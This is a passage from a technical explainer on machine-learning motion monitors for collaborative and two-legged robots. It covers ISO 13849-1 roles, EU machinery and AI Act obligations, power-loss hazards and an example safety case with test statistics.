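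Under another new clause, designers are to minimise people's motivation to defeat a safety function. False alarms are therefore a safety issue too, because a worker whose robot arm stops every half minute, as in the earlier example, will look for a way to switch the monitor off.

### Comfort, extra protection or the safety function itself

A monitor has to meet the requirements of ISO 13849-1 only if the risk assessment relies on it, because the standard covers only the safety-related parts of the control system.

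When the monitor is used only for comfort and efficiency, it helps the arm choose smoother routes, and a certified distance check protects the worker. The engineer mainly has to show that the monitor can't interfere with that check by raising a speed limit, reducing the required distance or delaying a stop, even if its software crashes or sends bad data. A simple way to achieve this is to let the distance check act directly on the brakes, with no input from the monitor.

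**Extra protection.** The monitor slows the arm early, so the certified protection acts less often and any contact is gentler. The certified protection must still be sufficient without the monitor. An engineer can check this by removing the monitor from the risk assessment. If the remaining risk is still acceptable, the monitor is only extra protection. If the risk is unacceptable because the engineer used the monitor to justify a faster arm or a lower performance level for the distance check, the monitor has become part of a safety function.

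Workers get used to an arm that slows down before they reach it. They may start to rely on this and move closer or faster than the risk assessment assumed. The engineer should therefore watch how people behave on the first day with the monitor and again after a few weeks.

If the monitor is itself the safety function, the arm comes closer than its full separation distance whenever the monitor raises no alarm. A missed alarm is therefore a dangerous failure, which BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines as one that stops a safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. All the requirements above apply in full, and a spread computed by the forecaster's own network can't meet them alone.

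The same score could serve all three uses, and switching between them may only require changing a speed setting. The safety documents should therefore state which use the engineer intends and who may change it.

### Machinery law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), repeals a 2006 directive and expressly includes software in its definition of a safety component. According to Mondaq's *New machinery regulation* (2023), software that performs a safety function and is sold separately needs a declaration of conformity, instructions and the CE mark. A company that sold a protective monitor as an add-on for other makers' robots would have to provide all three.

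For six categories of products, the manufacturer must also have an outside body assess conformity. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among them. A protective monitor that keeps training on the tracker's output while the robot works seems to belong in this category. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a network that is frozen after training, since such a network learned its behaviour from data but no longer evolves. A manufacturer should settle this question before starting the design, because an outside assessor will want to see how the training data were chosen.

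The AI Act is a separate law. The EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products covered by EU product legislation, according to a European Parliament summary.

The law firm Freshfields explains that AI in products under the Machinery Regulation now falls outside the direct scope of the AI Act's rules, so those rules will not start to apply directly to the monitor on the second date. Instead, the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act. The deadline for this is also 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

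Supporters of this change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of duties. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves a gap until the delegated act arrives. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The general duties for machines still apply, but the missing duties include data governance, which matters for a motion monitor because many of its likely faults come from who and what is in the training recordings. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily in the meantime.

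A monitor used only for comfort will probably face much lighter duties. Under the provisional agreement of May 2026, described in Mondaq's *Provisional Agreement Reached On AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026), functions that only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk if their failure creates no risk to health or safety. For robots, this will depend on whether the delegated act adopts the same distinction.

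### When cutting the power is the hazard

Most of the designs discussed so far assume that a robot is safe once it stops. This is usually true of an arm bolted to a table, because when the controller cuts the power, the brakes close and the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot needs power to stand, so cutting the power can itself be a hazard. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance, has to address this hazard. It is in preparation and planned for 2028.

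A rough calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall loses power while leaning by 5° and topples like a stiff, uniform pole. Its head hits the floor a little over a second later, at a speed of

v = √(3gL) = √(3 · 9.81 · 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the robot's height. A real robot would fold at the joints and fall differently, but anyone within about 1.7 m could be hit by a machine that has, on paper, been stopped.

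An alarm from the monitor should therefore trigger a different reaction. The robot could finish its step, move its arms away from the person and stand still under power, or lower itself into a crouch from which it can't fall far. These reactions take longer than closing a brake, so the alarm has to come earlier. They also depend on the battery, motors and balance controller, which all become part of the safety function. ISO 13849-1 already requires engineers to specify how a machine behaves when it loses energy, and DGUV notes that they can define two safety functions, one for when power is available and one for when it isn't.

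A false alarm can now injure someone as well as waste time. If each emergency crouch carries even a small chance of a fall, a monitor that triggers too often could cause more injuries than it prevents. To set the threshold, the engineer has to weigh the injuries the fallback might cause against those it might prevent, which requires data on how often the fallback itself goes wrong.

### A safety case for one monitor

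A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This outline is for a monitor that adds protection at the shared table by slowing the arm when the predicted spread at the worker's wrist is large. A certified distance check can stop the arm at any time. The numbers are examples.

The claim is that, for at least 90% of workers, the monitor slows the arm at least 0.3 seconds before the hand enters the arm's path in at least half of the events where the forecast had shown that path as empty. Also under this claim, the monitor raises no more than six false alarms an hour and never weakens the distance check. The claim is deliberately modest because the certified protection has to be sufficient without the monitor.

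*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) recommends that a safety claim state its operating conditions: the intended users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. For this robot, the conditions could be one trained adult at a time assembling one type of frame from two bins, under the factory's normal lighting, with no intended contact above a stated force. They should also specify the versions of the tracker and forecaster, the position of each camera, and the arm's top speed. A colleague who leans in to help is outside these conditions, so the robot needs a way to detect a second person.

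**Evidence.** By the zero-failure calculation from the previous section, the monitor would have to pass with all of 29 new workers to support the 90% figure with about 95% confidence. Each worker also needs enough events. With 20 events each, a sensible pass mark is 15 caught, because a monitor that catches only half would reach it 2% of the time. If such events occur once an hour, the test takes 580 hours of recorded work. Staging some of the events would shorten the test but make it less realistic.

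The engineer should also cover part of the camera's view, add noise and have people make movements that the training data lack. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest checking whether the robot becomes suitably cautious in such trials and whether its caution subsides with the uncertainty. They also propose a test of stated margins. For each planned movement, the robot predicts a lower bound on its smallest safety margin. The bound is set so that the true margin falls below it in at most a share α of validation trials. The robot may carry out the movement only if the bound is above zero; otherwise, it uses its fallback. With α = 5% and 400 trials, about 20 shortfalls would be acceptable on average, while 40 would show that the stated margins are too optimistic.

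The last group of tests looks at whether a fault in the monitor affects the certified protection. The tester freezes the monitor, feeds it absurd values and unplugs it, and checks each time that the distance check stops the arm as quickly as before.

**Monitoring in use.** The robot stores the score, the forecast, the later position of the hand and every action of the distance check. A stop by the distance check with no earlier slowdown is easy to count and is probably a missed alarm. The distance check uses a separate sensor, so the tracker's steady errors don't affect this count. If the tests predict two such stops a month, chance alone would produce six or more in fewer than 2% of months, so six is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. A sudden drop in the number of alarms also deserves attention, because it may mean that the monitor has failed rather than that the risk has fallen.

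**Withdrawal.** Any of these events should suspend the claim until somebody has reviewed the evidence:

- a contact above the permitted force, or a near miss that the monitor did not flag;
- more unflagged stops or false alarms than the agreed limit;
- a retrained forecaster, a new tracker version or a moved camera;
- a new part, tool, task or group of workers outside the operating conditions;
- signs that workers have bypassed the monitor or come to rely on it.

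After a suspension, the arm can keep working under its certified protection, at the speed and distance that would apply without a forecast. If the monitor were itself the safety function, a suspension would mean taking the robot out of service or rebuilding its protection around another sensor.
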